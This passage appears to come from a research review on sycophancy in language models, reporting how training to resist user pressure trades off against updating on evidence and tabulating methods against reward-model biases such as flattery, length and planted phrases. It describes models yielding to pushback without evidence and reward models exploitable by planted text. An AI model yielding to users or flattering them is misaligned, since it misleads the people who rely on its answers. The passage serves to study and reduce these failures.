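The researchers trained each model to resist pressure, using examples in which it kept a correct answer. On a fact-checking task, this reduced the rate at which Llama‑3.1‑8B abandoned correct answers by 32.9 percentage points. But the rate at which it corrected wrong answers after seeing evidence fell by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 points when the user presented the evidence as a personal opinion. The model's accuracy before any pushback fell by 7.1 points.

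On questions about obscure people and things, however, the same training cut the model's yielding by 41.9 points and made it more responsive to evidence. Across the two Llama models and Gemma, resistance training reduced yielding on all four tasks, but in nine of the twelve cases it also lowered at least one measure of justified updating, sometimes by only a few points. The training increased yielding on every task in the fourth model, Qwen3‑8B, which had seldom yielded before.

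Training on both kinds of example helped. On the fact-checking task, Llama‑3.1 gave in 26.4 points less than before and used evidence slightly better. But in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and task, the two abilities did not improve together. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviors, which would explain why changing one without the other is difficult. Their attempts to steer the two separately produced modest gains that depended on the model.

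A reward model that penalizes every change of answer after a user objects would probably face the same trade-off. The assistant has no reason to change its answer if a shopkeeper only repeats that the price should be $100, but it does have one if the shopkeeper explains that the second 20% applies to the original price, because the increase is then $20 and the price returns to $100.

None of the experiments in this table used copies, hearts or other reactions from a live product.

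| Method | Data needed | Bias addressed | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitRM | Positive reactions and silence | Unequal chances of reacting | Recovery of hidden ratings improved; more replies judged safe; sycophancy not measured |
| Retraining on rewritten pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Preference pairs and rewrites with the unwanted feature | Length, lists, jargon, flattery, vagueness | Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall but rose for flattery |
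| Penalty for score differences (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) | Preference pairs and a label for the unwanted feature | Any feature named in advance | Prompts with a planted phrase in all 50 replies fell from 92.67% to 19.78%; effects on accuracy elsewhere were mixed |
| CausalRM | Preference pairs | Features that don't help predict people's choices | More correct answers in mathematics; resisted a planted phrase |
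| Removing a direction (Fein and colleagues) | A small set of contrasting answers | Length and hedging | Both biases fell; sycophancy resisted |
| Length penalty (Lamparth and colleagues) | A count of tokens | Length | Replies became shorter, more confident and less accurate |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | The model's own outputs | Agreement against the model's own beliefs | Sycophancy fell about as much as with training on correct answers |
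| Training to resist pressure (Ma and colleagues) | Questions with known answers | Giving in without evidence | Yielding usually fell, often along with justified updating |
| Training on pressure and evidence together (Ma and colleagues) | Known answers and supporting evidence | Giving in without evidence and ignoring evidence | Both improved in 9 of 16 cases |
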